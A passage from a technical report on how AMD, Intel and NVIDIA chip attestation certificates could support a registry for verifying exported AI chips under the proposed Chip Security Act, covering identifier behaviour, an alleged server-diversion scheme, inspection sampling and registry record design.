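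To encrypt a provider's key for one CPU, AMD has to know which CPU it is for, so AMD may be able to list the CPUs on which each enrolled provider has loaded its key. Such a list would be more useful to an export authority than the certificate, but AMD's certificate definition doesn't specify whether AMD keeps one.

#### What the provider's name proves

A valid VLEK report shows that AMD gave a key to a provider with that name and that someone loaded the key into a genuine AMD CPU. AMD encrypts the key for a particular device, so the provider must have requested it for that device or given its access to someone who did.

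The name doesn't establish who owns the CPU, where it is or who uses it. Suppose the Malaysian data centre leases the example server to an enrolled cloud company, which rents it to an AI developer. The certificate would name the cloud company, but not the data centre that owns the server or the developer that uses it. If the data centre runs the server itself without enrolling with AMD, there is no VLEK certificate.

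The registry would also have to match the text in `csp_id` to a legal entity. The text comes from a login certificate, which might name a brand, a department or a subsidiary.

A registry should therefore require a report signed with the VCEK and accept a VLEK-signed report only as a supplement. According to the Linux kernel documentation, software in the virtual machine can choose which key signs a report when requesting it. An enrolled provider could return two reports for the same nonce, one signed with each key. The VCEK report would identify the CPU and the VLEK report would identify the provider, and the registry could check that both contain the same `CHIP_ID`.

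### The fields in Intel's certificate

Intel's equivalent is the certificate for the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Intel introduced this certificate for Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects parts of a program in areas of memory called enclaves. Intel also uses it for TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. An Intel enclave uses the PCK to certify a second key, which signs the final report.

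The fields come from Intel's specification (2020). Some appear only in certificates for servers that can hold several CPUs, which Intel calls multi-package platforms.

| Field | Size or values | Content | Found on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Provisioning ID (PPID) | 16 bytes | Identifies one CPU, or one multi-socket platform | All |
| FMSPC | 6 bytes | Family, model, stepping (silicon revision), platform type and any customised version | All |
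| Component security versions | 16 numbers | Security versions of 16 hardware and software components | All |
| CPUSVN | 16 bytes | The CPU's security version as a single value | All |
| PCESVN | A number | Security version of the enclave that uses the PCK | All |
| PCE-ID | 2 bytes | Which version of that enclave generated the PPID and the key | All |
| SGX type | Standard or Scalable | Kind of SGX | All |
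| Platform Instance ID | 16 bytes | Identifies one assembled set of CPUs | Multi-socket only |
| Dynamic Platform | Yes or no | Whether the owner can add CPUs to the platform | Multi-socket only |
| Cached Keys | Yes or no | Whether Intel stores the platform's keys | Multi-socket only |
| SMT Enabled | Yes or no | Whether each core runs several threads at once | Multi-socket only |

The issuer's name shows whether the identity belongs to a chip or a platform. "Intel SGX PCK Processor CA" issues certificates for single-CPU systems, and "Intel SGX PCK Platform CA" issues them for multi-socket systems. A registry should read this name first, because the PPID has the same length and label in both cases.

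Intel platforms, like AMD CPUs, have many certificates because the key depends on the security versions. Intel's certificate service can return a certificate for every security level it has configured for a platform in response to a single request. The PPID is the same in all of these certificates because it doesn't depend on the security versions. Unlike AMD, Intel gives certificates real serial numbers and maintains separate revocation lists for the two issuers, so it can revoke an individual certificate.

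The FMSPC field comes closest to indicating who first bought a CPU. It can indicate a customised version of a CPU, and if Intel made that version for a single large customer, Intel would know who that customer was. But the field contains only a code, and after a resale it would be misleading about who owns the CPU.

Intel also publishes tables for converting the security versions into a status such as "UpToDate", "OutOfDate" or "Revoked". An untouched server can go from "UpToDate" to "OutOfDate" when Intel begins to enforce a new fix. Verifiers can choose between Intel's standard and early enforcement timetables, so two verifiers can reach different results for the same server on the same day. A registry should store the raw versions along with the status and the timetable used to determine it. Otherwise, an inspector might mistake a routine change in Intel's tables for a change to the servers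 in Malaysia.

### How two Intel CPUs become one platform

On a server with one CPU, the PCK derives from a secret in that CPU. On a server with several, it derives from keys that the CPUs share, and those keys don't exist until somebody assembles the server. Intel's guide to multi-socket systems describes the process:

1. When the server first starts with SGX on, the CPUs' microcode generates a random set of platform keys.
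2. Each CPU encrypts a copy of these keys with its own hardware key. The BIOS, the server's start-up software, stores the encrypted copies, called key blobs, for later starts.
3. The microcode produces a platform manifest. It describes all the CPUs, includes a signature from each one and contains the platform keys in a form that only the registration service can decrypt.
4. The operator sends the manifest to Intel's registration service. Intel looks up each CPU in its database and refuses the platform if a CPU is unknown or revoked, or if the CPUs aren't compatible with each other.
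5. Intel records the platform and can then issue certificates for it.

The PPID comes from the shared platform keys, so the two CPUs in the example server have the same PPID. Each CPU also has its own 128-bit identifier, the Provisioning Registration ID, which Intel uses during registration but doesn't include in the certificate.

A server can run SGX without registering, but then nobody outside can verify it. Intel's software for automatic registration is off by default. If the American exporter ships the server without registering it, the server may get its first PPID in Malaysia, after the export papers are complete.

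The operator can register a platform directly or indirectly, and can't change the method later for that platform identity. With direct registration, Intel stores the platform keys and sets the Cached Keys field to "yes". Anyone with the PPID can then request certificates. With indirect registration, Intel uses the manifest to generate a certificate and then discards the keys, so the operator has to supply the manifest again for each later request. To fetch certificates without the operator's help, a registry should require direct registration or obtain its own copy of the manifest.

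### What happens when a CPU changes

AMD's hardware ID stays with the chip when the chip moves to another machine, while Intel's PPID depends on what the owner does with the platform keys.

| Event | AMD version of the server | Intel version of the server |
|---|---|---|
| Security update | Same hardware IDs, new keys | Same PPID, new PCK |
| Operator swaps the CPUs between sockets | No change | No change |
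| Operator removes one CPU | One hardware ID disappears | Same PPID |
| Operator replaces one CPU and adds the new one to the platform | One new hardware ID | Same PPID |
| Operator replaces one CPU and sets up the platform afresh | One new hardware ID | New PPID |
| Operator resets SGX to factory settings | Not applicable | New PPID for the same CPUs |
| Operator moves to another registration service | Not applicable | New PPID for the same CPUs |

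After a security update, the operator of an Intel server must send a new manifest to the registration service before Intel can issue a certificate for the new security level. Intel says such updates generally come no more than twice a year. An operator who forgets this step will look uncooperative to a registry, even though the server has only become harder to verify.

Replacing a CPU without changing the PPID requires Intel's cooperation. The server starts with SGX off and produces a request containing the new CPU's identity. Intel checks that the new CPU is genuine, unrevoked and compatible, and returns a signed membership certificate. After a restart, the existing CPU shares the platform keys with the new one. An operator could replace both original CPUs this way, one after the other, and keep the original PPID. The registry would show no difference, although Intel would have approved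 both replacements.

The Dynamic Platform field, which records whether the owner can add CPUs to the existing platform, offers some protection. A registry could require this field to be "no", so that every replacement would appear as a new PPID. However, a legitimate repair would then also look like a new server.

A factory reset causes the opposite problem. The CPUs generate new random keys and become what Intel calls a new platform instance. Intel designed this partly so that a server's next owner doesn't inherit the old identity. A reset would also help an operator whose server is on a watch list, because the same two CPUs, once registered again, would have a PPID not previously recorded in any registry. Intel could recognise them, since the new manifest has to include signatures from the same two chips, but an outsider with only the certificate could not.

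Backups might let two servers have the same PPID. Intel lets the owner switch on an option to copy the key blobs out of the server and restore them later. According to the guide, removing a CPU doesn't disturb the platform keys. An operator might therefore be able to duplicate a PPID by moving one of the two CPUs to a second server and restoring its blob there. The BIOS checks that the blobs are consistent with the platform, which may prevent this, but the guide doesn't explain what the check compares. A registry should ask Intel, or test this on two spare servers, before it treats one PPID as one machine.

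According to the guide, an owner can replace Intel's registration service with another while SGX is off. This is less of a threat if the registry accepts only certificates that lead back to Intel's root key, because certificates from another service wouldn't.

### How the makers limit exposure of the identifiers

A permanent identifier would let a cloud customer work out which machine it was on, or recognise the same machine months later. AMD and Intel both restrict who can see the identifier, and these restrictions also affect a registry.

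AMD's download service has no function for listing CPUs, and it returns an error for a hardware ID that doesn't exist. Even the short IDs on Turin have about 18 quintillion possible values, too many to guess. Masking can hide the chip's ID in the signed report, and the VLEK lets a provider prove that it uses genuine AMD CPUs without giving each customer a certificate for a specific one. Every certificate request includes the hardware ID, so AMD can still see which CPU someone is about to verify unless the verifier uses a stored copy of the certificate.

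A registry that already has the CPUs' hardware IDs on record may still be able to identify a CPU when masking hides its ID. If the CPU still signs with the VCEK, the registry can use the reported security versions to fetch the certificate for each ID on record, two for the example server, and check which key verifies the signature. This method fails if masking also removes the signature or if the report is signed with a VLEK. A licence condition requiring the operator to switch masking off for registry readings would be simpler.

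Intel encrypts the PPID before it leaves the server in a certificate request. The encryption includes random data, so the same PPID looks different each time. This prevents an observer from linking two requests, but it also means that a registry using the encrypted PPID as its database key would create a new record at every reading. For local bookkeeping, Intel's tools instead use `QE_ID`, a platform identifier that is generated by an enclave and isn't a hardware identifier. The operator can replace it with a value of its choice, so a registry that used `QE_ID` as its key would have to trust the operator.

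The registry should get the PPID from the finished certificate, where it is readable. The manifest contains more sensitive identifiers, and Intel's BIOS design limits access to it. Once software confirms that registration is complete, the BIOS stops providing the manifest when the server restarts. Virtual machines can't access it by default. The registry therefore has to arrange to get a copy from whoever first sets up the server, or wait for the next security update, when the CPUs produce a new manifest.

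### Registering the two CPUs

For the AMD version of the example server, the registry opens two records, one for each hardware ID. Each record uses the product name and hardware ID as its database key. The registry adds the security versions, the report and the certificate at every reading.

Obtaining a report from each CPU may take some work, because a report has only one `CHIP_ID` field and a virtual machine may use both sockets. Glaze's draft implies the latter by including a policy flag that restricts a virtual machine to one socket. The registry should test whether the operator can produce a report from each CPU on demand, for instance by running one virtual machine per socket. If every report comes from the same CPU, the registry should mark the second hardware ID as the operator's unverified claim.

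Before automating the check for Turin CPUs, the registry should also compare the ID in the report with the one in the certificate. Glaze's draft gives the report's ID field 64 bytes and cites an edition of AMD's certificate specification from before Turin, when the two IDs had the same length. The ID in a Turin certificate is 8 bytes, so a strict comparison with the 64-byte field would reject every Turin CPU.

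For the Intel version, the registry opens one record for the platform. The server then has nine identities that a maker has signed, eight for GPUs and one for the pair of CPUs. The record should contain these values:

| Value | Reason to store it |
|---|---|
| PPID | Database key for the platform |
| Platform Instance ID | Second check that the platform is the same |
| FMSPC | CPU type |
| Dynamic Platform and Cached Keys | Whether CPUs can change under the same PPID, and whether the registry can fetch certificates with it |
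| Security versions, at each reading | Firmware state |
| Number of CPUs, their labels and the name of whoever inspected them | The certificate doesn't include them |
| Copy of the manifest, if the operator agrees | Lets the registry request certificates after indirect registration |

The authority would need Intel's help to register individual Intel CPUs. Intel's registration service already receives every CPU's signature and checks it against a database of the CPUs Intel has made. But Intel's public interface returns only the PPID to someone who registers a platform, or an error code if a CPU is unknown, revoked or incompatible. If Intel agreed to tell the authority when a known CPU appeared under a new PPID, that would solve most of the problem without changing the hardware.

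Until then, the registry can use GPU keys to help recognize a server whose PPID has changed. Suppose the Malaysian operator resets the Intel platform during a repair. At the next reading, the registry finds an unknown PPID alongside eight GPU keys it already has on record, so it can ask the operator for an explanation and link the new record to the old one. If the operator had instead moved the CPUs to a server without those GPUs and reset them there, the registry would see only that the old PPID no longer appeared in readings.

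## What export control needs to know and what the certificates leave out

The makers' certificates establish that each chip in the example server is genuine and identify its approximate model. They also identify the individual unit, except where several Intel CPUs share an identity. An export authority also needs to know who holds and uses the chips, where they are and under which licence they were exported, but the certificates contain almost none of that. The authority's duties come from existing licence rules and from the Chip Security Act, a bill that the US Congress was close to passing in early December 2026.

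### The Chip Security Act and its status

Advanced AI chips already need an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency in the US Department of Commerce. The Act would also require checks on what happens to the chips after export.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then worked to attach it to the annual defence bill. The full House had passed its version of that bill by mid-October, as Cooper and Burke noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). By November, the Senate's version included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

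On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Act in the final package. The journalist Maggie Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations, reported that his was the last approval needed and that the Act had changed little. Her sources expected congressional leaders to release the final text as soon as that week. Congress still had to pass the package.

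*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is a detailed recent version. Bill Huizenga, a Republican sponsor of the Act, offered it for the House defence bill on 28 June. It is only a proposal, and lawmakers circulated revised language in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Someone building a registry can plan with Huizenga's text but should check every provision against the law as enacted.

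### What the Act would require

Huizenga's text gives Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether the product was illegally diverted to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country Commerce names. If the Act became law in late December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on its chosen mechanisms in July 2027, propose rules in September and issue a final rule in December.

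The word "mechanism" suggests something inside the chip, but the definition is much wider. It admits:

- **On-site audits:** periodic audits or inventories at the end user's approved destination.
- **Company certifications:** periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for. They must come from a company with its headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries or another party that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce must also be satisfied that the company keeps continuous, secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal.
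- **Latency checks:** a trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip and uses the delay before the answer to limit how far away the chip can be. The text specifies secure software or firmware for this.
- **Other methods:** anything else that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce could require different methods for different regions and companies. The American seller might have to arrange audits in Malaysia, while a US cloud company running an identical server there could certify its own stock. The registry therefore needs a field for the method that applies to each server.

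The Act calls companies' promises about their inventory "attestations", a term easily confused with the attestation reports that chips sign. The companies' attestations involve no cryptography, and Huizenga's text doesn't mention device certificates. Of the three named methods, only the latency check needs a response from the chip, and an auditor could comply by reading the stickers on the hardware.

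The Act attaches its main requirement to the exported product, but chipmakers would also have duties. It would exempt companies that only manufacture chips to someone else's design, but not NVIDIA, which designs its GPUs. Commerce could also demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. It could use that power to ask NVIDIA for a list linking board serial numbers to device identity keys.

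The definition of a covered chip does not include CPUs, so the two in the example server would matter only as parts of a covered computer. They would still help the registry recognise the server, and the GPUs' confidential mode depends on them.

#### Reporting a diversion

The duty to report has weakened over successive drafts. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) required a licence holder to promptly report any credible information that a chip was not at the location on the licence application, had gone to a different user, or had been the target of tampering. The March 2026 committee version (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*) required Commerce to include a reporting duty in its final rule, but under Huizenga's text the rule "may include" one.

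The trigger for a report also changed. Under the 2025 draft, the licence holder needed credible information that something was wrong. Under the 2026 versions, a report is due if, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. If Commerce had chosen a method that relied on challenges and the Malaysian operator stopped answering them, that alone could require a report.

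The newer trigger is narrower in another respect. An unauthorised move from Malaysia to Thailand would put the server in the wrong place under the 2025 draft, but under the newer trigger it would count as a diversion to a destination of concern only if Commerce had named Thailand. A mechanism that could only show that a server was not in certain countries might therefore satisfy the Act while leaving the registry with a wrong address.

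#### No order for a kill switch

Huizenga's text includes a disclaimer that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let someone disable the chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it from working outside a permitted area. The text also doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

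The disclaimer limits what the Act orders, but it does not amount to a ban on kill switches, and a separate clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. Anyone building a registry to meet the Act should still assume that a GPU marked as diverted will keep running, and that the authority will respond with investigations, penalties and refused licences.

### Dummy servers and moved stickers

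Prosecutors have alleged a scheme that exploited a weakness in the inspectors' method. In March 2026 the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against three men over servers assembled in the United States. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that one was a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, one a sales manager in its Taiwan office and one a contractor. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which has said it is cooperating with law enforcement, Fortune (2026) reported.

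According to the allegations, the men arranged to ship about $2.5 billion worth of servers through Taiwan to another company, which repackaged them for China. CFO Dive, quoting the indictment, dates the purchases to 2024 and 2025. The men allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas in the other company's warehouses to convince the manufacturer's compliance team that the servers were still in Southeast Asia.

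Commerce planned its own inspection for December 2025. Beforehand, one of the defendants and a broker allegedly unpacked dummy servers, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, reattached them and put the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reported that the indictment cites surveillance footage of this. Singh and colleagues say the stickers came from the real machines.

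The indictment doesn't explain how the physical inspections worked, according to TechRadar, so it is unclear whether inspectors ever tried to switch a server on. TechRadar gives the GPU models as the H100, H200 and B200, all of which can sign reports. Suppose the inspectors had sent a signed challenge to every GPU:

| Part of the alleged scheme | Would the challenge have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| Non-working replicas | Yes, if the inspector knew that any answer came from the machine in front of them |
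| Stickers moved to the replicas | Yes, on the same condition, because a sticker cannot sign |
| False documents | No |
| Repackaging and shipment to China | No |
| Present location and users of the real servers | No |

The condition in the first row is essential because the real servers still had their private keys after they left. If an inspector in Washington had sent the challenges over the internet, the people running the servers in China could have answered with the correct identities and fresh nonces. Someone could also hide a small computer in a replica to forward the inspector's nonce to a real GPU abroad. An inspector on site should therefore cut the server off from every network, including wireless ones, switch it on and collect the reports on their own equipment.

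The registry also needs each server's GPU keys, recorded before export, so that an inspector could read the server's sticker, look up its eight keys and require responses from those GPUs. Otherwise, an operator could pass the inspection by borrowing eight genuine GPUs for the day.

If a server fails to respond, that would not by itself prove fraud, since a real server may be broken or lack a suitable software set-up. The inspector would have to open the case, where the absence of GPUs in a replica would be fairly obvious.

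An inspector cannot unpack and start thousands of boxed servers, but testing a random sample can expose a large fraud. If a fraction *f* of the servers are dummies and the inspector tests *n* of them, the chance of missing every dummy is about (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*. If half the servers are dummies, ten tests would miss them all about once in a thousand inspections. If 5 per cent are dummies, the inspector would need 59 tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. These figures do not hold if the operator chooses the sample.

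It also fails if the operator has time to prepare. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the Act requires only "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. The alleged relabelling before a scheduled visit supports the objection. Commerce could still arrange unannounced audits under the same wording, so whether operators get time to prepare depends on how Commerce writes the rule.

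### The facts that follow from the duties

Twelve facts cover what the authority would have to establish for the example server. Most follow from particular duties:

- **Licensing** requires the model, because the model determines which controls apply. It also requires the controlled performance class and the licence itself, with the place and user that the applicant declared.
- **Checking ownership and location**, which Huizenga's text authorises Commerce to do, requires the owner and the location. It also requires proof that the chip is authentic and a way to identify the individual unit, or the authority would not know whose location it had checked.
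- **Keeping a record of chips abroad**, another optional power in the text, requires the current end user of each one.
- **Company certifications** require the operator, because Commerce has to judge who controls the chips. They also require the authority to know which chips are in service and which are lost or scrapped.
- **Reporting tampering** requires the firmware state, although altered firmware is only one form of tampering.

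Information about end use comes from sources other than the certificates, such as the interim rule Commerce issued on 16 November 2026 on renting restricted chips through overseas data centres.

Huizenga's text doesn't define "end-user". Its phrase "the end-user's approved destination" suggests the party named on the licence, which for the example server would probably be the data centre. But an AI developer in another country might be using the GPUs. A single "end user" field in a registry could record only one of them, so the registry needs separate fields for owner, operator and end user, even where the law uses one word.

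Commerce might never build such a registry, because the text allows the record but does not require it. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, since it would help enforcement now and could help verify a treaty later. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the March version, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), allows for ten more full-time employees at BIS and $12 million over 2026 to 2031. The tasks it lists include writing regulations and processing licences, but not running a registry.

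### Required facts against certified facts

The table compares the twelve facts with what the makers' certificates and signed reports supply. In the last column, "record" means a registry record, and "existing-chip software" includes firmware.

| Fact | NVIDIA GPU | AMD CPU | Intel CPU | Likely source of what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing missing |
| Model | Product, perhaps not the exact version | Family only | Type code | Record, from the invoice or label |
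| Controlled performance class | No | No | No | Record, by lookup from the model |
| Individual unit | Yes, by device identity key | Yes, by hardware ID | Only the platform, if it has several CPUs | Record, with Intel's help for single CPUs |
| Firmware state | In the signed report | In the signed report | In the signed report | Existing-chip software, at each reading |
| Owner | No | No | No | Record |
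| Operator | No | Sometimes a cloud provider's name | No | Record |
| End user | No | No | No | Record, with existing-chip software as a check |
| End use | No | No | No | Record for the declared use; existing-chip software or new hardware to check it |
| Location | No | No | No | Record for the address; existing-chip software for a latency check |
| Licence | No | No | No | Record |
| In service or lost | Only that the chip answered | Only that the chip answered | Only that the chip answered | Record, with regular signed reports |

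Records could supply most of the missing facts, so a registry doesn't require a new generation of chips. But owners have the most reason to lie about location and end use, so the authority will want evidence of both that doesn't depend on the owner's word.

Whether a GPU is "in service or lost" may be harder to record than it looks. When a GPU stops responding, the registry has to ask the operator why. The registry can record a theft report or a certificate of destruction, but a signed response from the "destroyed" GPU a month later would show that the entry was wrong.

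#### Performance class comes from a lookup

The performance class determines whether the controls apply to a chip, but none of the three makers certifies it. Huizenga's text defines covered products by their export classification codes, mainly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers. Officials and exporters assign a code by comparing a product's specifications with the rules. To find a chip's code from its certificate, the registry needs a table that lists the code for each model.

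The lookup is only as reliable as the model name used for it. The code "GH100" in NVIDIA's driver manifests refers to the Hopper chip, which may be too broad because more than one product can use the same chip. AMD's "Milan-B0" covers many CPUs, though this matters less because the Act excludes CPUs. The registry should look up the exact product and record how it determined the product's name.

A GPU's export-control class can change after the GPU is made. Huizenga's text orders Commerce to routinely modify the definition of covered products. Licensing also varies by model and date. According to Eastland, the Trump administration has allowed H200 sales to Chinese customers case by case, whereas another bill in the defence package would block sales of Blackwell-class GPUs for at least 18 months. If NVIDIA had certified each GPU's class in the factory, some of those certificates would now be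 out of date. A registry should store each GPU's model as fixed, and its class with the date of the rule that set it.

### Why the makers leave the other facts out

NVIDIA can't certify the buyer's name, the export licence, the Malaysian address or the developer who rents the GPUs, because none of these is settled when it signs the device identity certificate.

Many of these facts also change. Editing a certificate invalidates its signature, so to update them the issuer has to sign a new certificate and revoke the old one.

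If NVIDIA had put the American seller's name in the device identity certificates of the eight GPUs, it would have to issue eight new certificates after the sale to Malaysia. It would also have to get them to the server, because each GPU supplies its own certificate during a check. If NVIDIA left the old certificates valid, both sets would pass and a verifier could not tell which owner was current. If it revoked them, any verifier that received an old copy would treat a genuine GPU as compromised, and NVIDIA's guide advises users to stop using a device in that case. The same problem would arise with every resale, new lease or change of address.

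Privacy is another reason to keep the owner, the licence and the address out of the certificate chain. Tenants receive the chain when they check a rented GPU, so every tenant would see those details. AMD and Intel already restrict access to bare hardware identifiers, so they would probably object to adding names.

AMD could in principle add a chip's current owner to its ordinary chip certificates, since it generates them on request and already names cloud providers in another type of certificate. But it would have to collect reports of ownership changes from customers and resellers around the world and decide which to believe. AMD would then be running an ownership registry, and its signature would prove that it had recorded the owner's name but wouldn't prove that the name was correct.

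## Adding owner, customer and status through a registry

A registry can attach the owner, operator, end user and status of each GPU to its device identity key, which stays the same when those facts change. Whoever builds the registry has to decide who may change an entry and what proof each change requires.

### Enrolling a chip

Enrolment opens a chip's record and fills it in for the first time. For the example server, it should take place in the United States before the exporter packs the machine:

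1. The registry chooses the index value, which its software will use to find the record. For an NVIDIA GPU, this is the fingerprint of the device identity public key. For an AMD CPU, it is the product name and hardware ID, and for an Intel server, the PPID. The registry puts the maker's name in front so that values from different makers can't collide.
2. The registry sends a nonce, and the chip returns its signed report and certificate chain. The verifier checks both, derives the index value and searches for an existing record. If it finds one, enrolment stops, because either someone has enrolled the chip before or someone is presenting the same chip twice.
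3. A person reads the sticker on the board while the chip is answering. The registry stores the serial number with that person's name.
4. The registry asks the maker which company first bought the chip and enters that company as the first owner.

The fourth step often won't produce the name of the exporter or the data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that some customers buy directly from NVIDIA, some from server builders such as Dell or Lenovo, and others through a few large distributors, which usually sell to resellers. NVIDIA's sales ledger may therefore show only that a server builder bought the eight GPUs. The registry would then need a record of the builder's sale to the American exporter, or the ownership history would start with the exporter's own claim.

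A sales ledger probably lists boards by serial number, so reading the sticker in step 3 also connects the ledger to the key. A list from NVIDIA that matched serial numbers to keys would be more reliable.

### The fields of one record

This is a record for one GPU:

| Field | Content | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Index value | Fingerprint of the device identity public key | NVIDIA |
| Cross-references | Board serial number, UEID, model | Whoever enrolled the GPU, and NVIDIA for the model |
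| Server | Record number of the server that contains the GPU | Operator |
| Owner | Legal name, country, company registration number | Both parties to the last transfer |
| Operator | The same details | Owner and operator |
| End user | Each customer, with start and end dates | Operator |
| Custodian | Carrier or repair centre that has the GPU for now | Custodian |
| Site | Street address | Operator |
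| Export licence | Licence number, with the place and user it names | BIS |
| Status | In transit, in service, in repair, missing or scrapped | Owner, with evidence |
| Last answer | Date and original of the last valid signed report | The GPU |
| Previous entry | Hash of the record before the latest change | Registry |

*AI Chip Smuggling into China*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests a shorter list. Exporters would give BIS the chips' models, their serial numbers or a more secure identifier, the end user and the facilities that will house them. That is enough to describe a shipment, while the extra fields in the longer list cover what happens later. For example, a repair centre holds a GPU without owning it, so a record with only an owner field would be wrong about who has it as soon as it left for repair.

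The last field holds a hash of the previous entry, which helps reveal tampering by the registry's own staff. If a clerk altered an old entry, it would no longer match the hash stored in the next one, breaking the link to every later entry. The registry should never delete an entry, even after the GPU has been scrapped.

### Why both parties should sign a transfer

The registry should require the seller and the buyer to sign the same statement for each sale, listing the index values, the two parties, the date, the new site and the licence. If only one signature were needed, a seller could assign missing GPUs to a company that never received them, or a thief could claim stolen GPUs as the buyer.

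The registry can also tie the GPU to that statement. It adds a random number to the finished statement, hashes the result and sends the hash to the GPU as the nonce. NVIDIA's nonce is 256 bits long, so it can hold a SHA-256 hash, a common type. The GPU's signed report then includes this hash, which links the report to one particular transfer and shows that somebody had access to the GPU after the registry issued the random number.

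GPUs can't answer a challenge while packed for shipping, so the seller should run one before packing them and the buyer should run another after installing them. Until the second answer arrives, the registry should list the GPUs as "in transit" and hold the seller responsible for them, which gives the seller a reason to follow up with a buyer who hasn't reported back.

US law doesn't currently give sellers much reason to do so. According to Avellar and Grunewald, NVIDIA and the server builders aren't liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they know that the reseller plans to divert them. Foreign resellers are still bound by US export rules, but BIS may be unable to see their records. The duty to sign would have to come from a regulation, a licence condition or the sales contract. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) suggests a similar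 clause, under which buyers would promise to obtain the appropriate BIS licence before reselling. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a think tank in Washington.)

Even with all these signatures, the registry can verify only which chip responded and which companies' keys were used to sign, not whether the named owner is the real one. A front company can have a genuine registration number, keep its own signing key and answer every challenge on time while running the GPUs for somebody else. The company that allegedly repackaged the Supermicro servers for China could presumably have signed for them too.

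Checking the name requires investigating the company. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters search corporate filings for hidden links to restricted firms. They regard this as a screen before export, not as a way to monitor buyers afterwards. A registry could also run the search whenever a new buyer signs a transfer.

### The example server from export to repair

The GPUs in the example server are numbered 1 to 8. The Malaysian data centre installs the server, later sells GPUs 5 to 8 to another Malaysian company and then sends GPU 2 for repair.

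| Event | Who signs | Response from the GPUs | Records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | US exporter and data centre | All eight answer before packing | Transfer pending, status "in transit" |
| Installation | Data centre | All eight answer again | Data centre is the owner, status "in service" |
| Resale of GPUs 5 to 8 | Data centre and buyer | The four answer before removal and again in the buyer's server | New owner, operator and site for four GPUs; the old server's record lists four |
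| GPU 2 goes for repair | Data centre and repair centre | None, if the GPU is dead | Same owner, repair centre as custodian, status "in repair" |
| A replacement arrives | Repair centre and data centre | The new GPU answers | New record for GPU 9, with a note that it replaces GPU 2 |

The resale doesn't cross a border, but US export rules also cover transfers within a country, so the registry should check whether the sale needs a licence before accepting the two signatures. If the buyer never signs, GPUs 5 to 8 stay on the data centre's records, and the data centre will have to explain why they have stopped responding.

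Someone who has diverted a GPU can claim it is being repaired, because nobody expects a broken GPU to answer a challenge. Requiring the repair centre's signature makes this claim harder to fake, and the registry should also set a deadline for the GPU's return. If GPU 2 comes back, it will answer with its old key. If the repair centre sends another GPU with the same sticker, the different key will reveal the swap. If the repair centre keeps GPU 2, its record stays open until the centre repairs, resells or scraps it.

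The failure rate provides another check on reports of broken GPUs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a site with 1,000 GPUs would replace four or five a year. The CNAS paper estimated a rate of about 5 per cent for the A100 by adjusting the manufacturer's specification with data from an older supercomputer. The observed figure is better evidence, although it comes from one centre. An operator that reported 50 broken GPUs out of 1,000 in a year should be questioned, because that is about 11 times the observed rate.

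Before scrapping a GPU, the owner should have it answer one last challenge, and a witness should then watch its destruction and sign the registry entry. If the GPU is dead and can't answer, the evidence of its identity is weaker. The registry could then ask the owner to return it to NVIDIA, which may be able to read its identity by other means.

### Formats for the record

Four kinds of format could carry these facts. The table splits ownership vouchers into two rows because the two standards work differently.

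| Format | Who signs | How a change is made | Must the chip cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain database | The registry, if anyone | The registry adds an entry | No |
| Platform certificate | Server builder, then integrators or resellers | A further certificate lists the changes | The GPUs need not; the server's security chip must stay the same |
| Owner-issued certificate | Data-centre operator or tenant | The new owner issues a certificate and loads it into the device | Yes |
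| RFC 8366 voucher | Maker or its delegate | The maker issues a new voucher | Only when the device joins its owner's network |
| FIDO Device Onboard voucher | Each owner in turn | The present owner signs the device over to the next | Only when the device joins its owner's network |

A plain database can hold every field, and an official can correct a mistake in minutes, but readers have to trust whoever runs it.

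Platform certificates describe a whole machine. They are standardised by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that also standardises the TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a security chip found in many servers. Its *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) requires the certificate to identify the machine's manufacturer, model and TPM, and allows it to list the components' serial numbers. A reseller that changes the machine can issue a "delta" certificate, which refers to the previous certificate and lists only what the reseller added, altered or removed.

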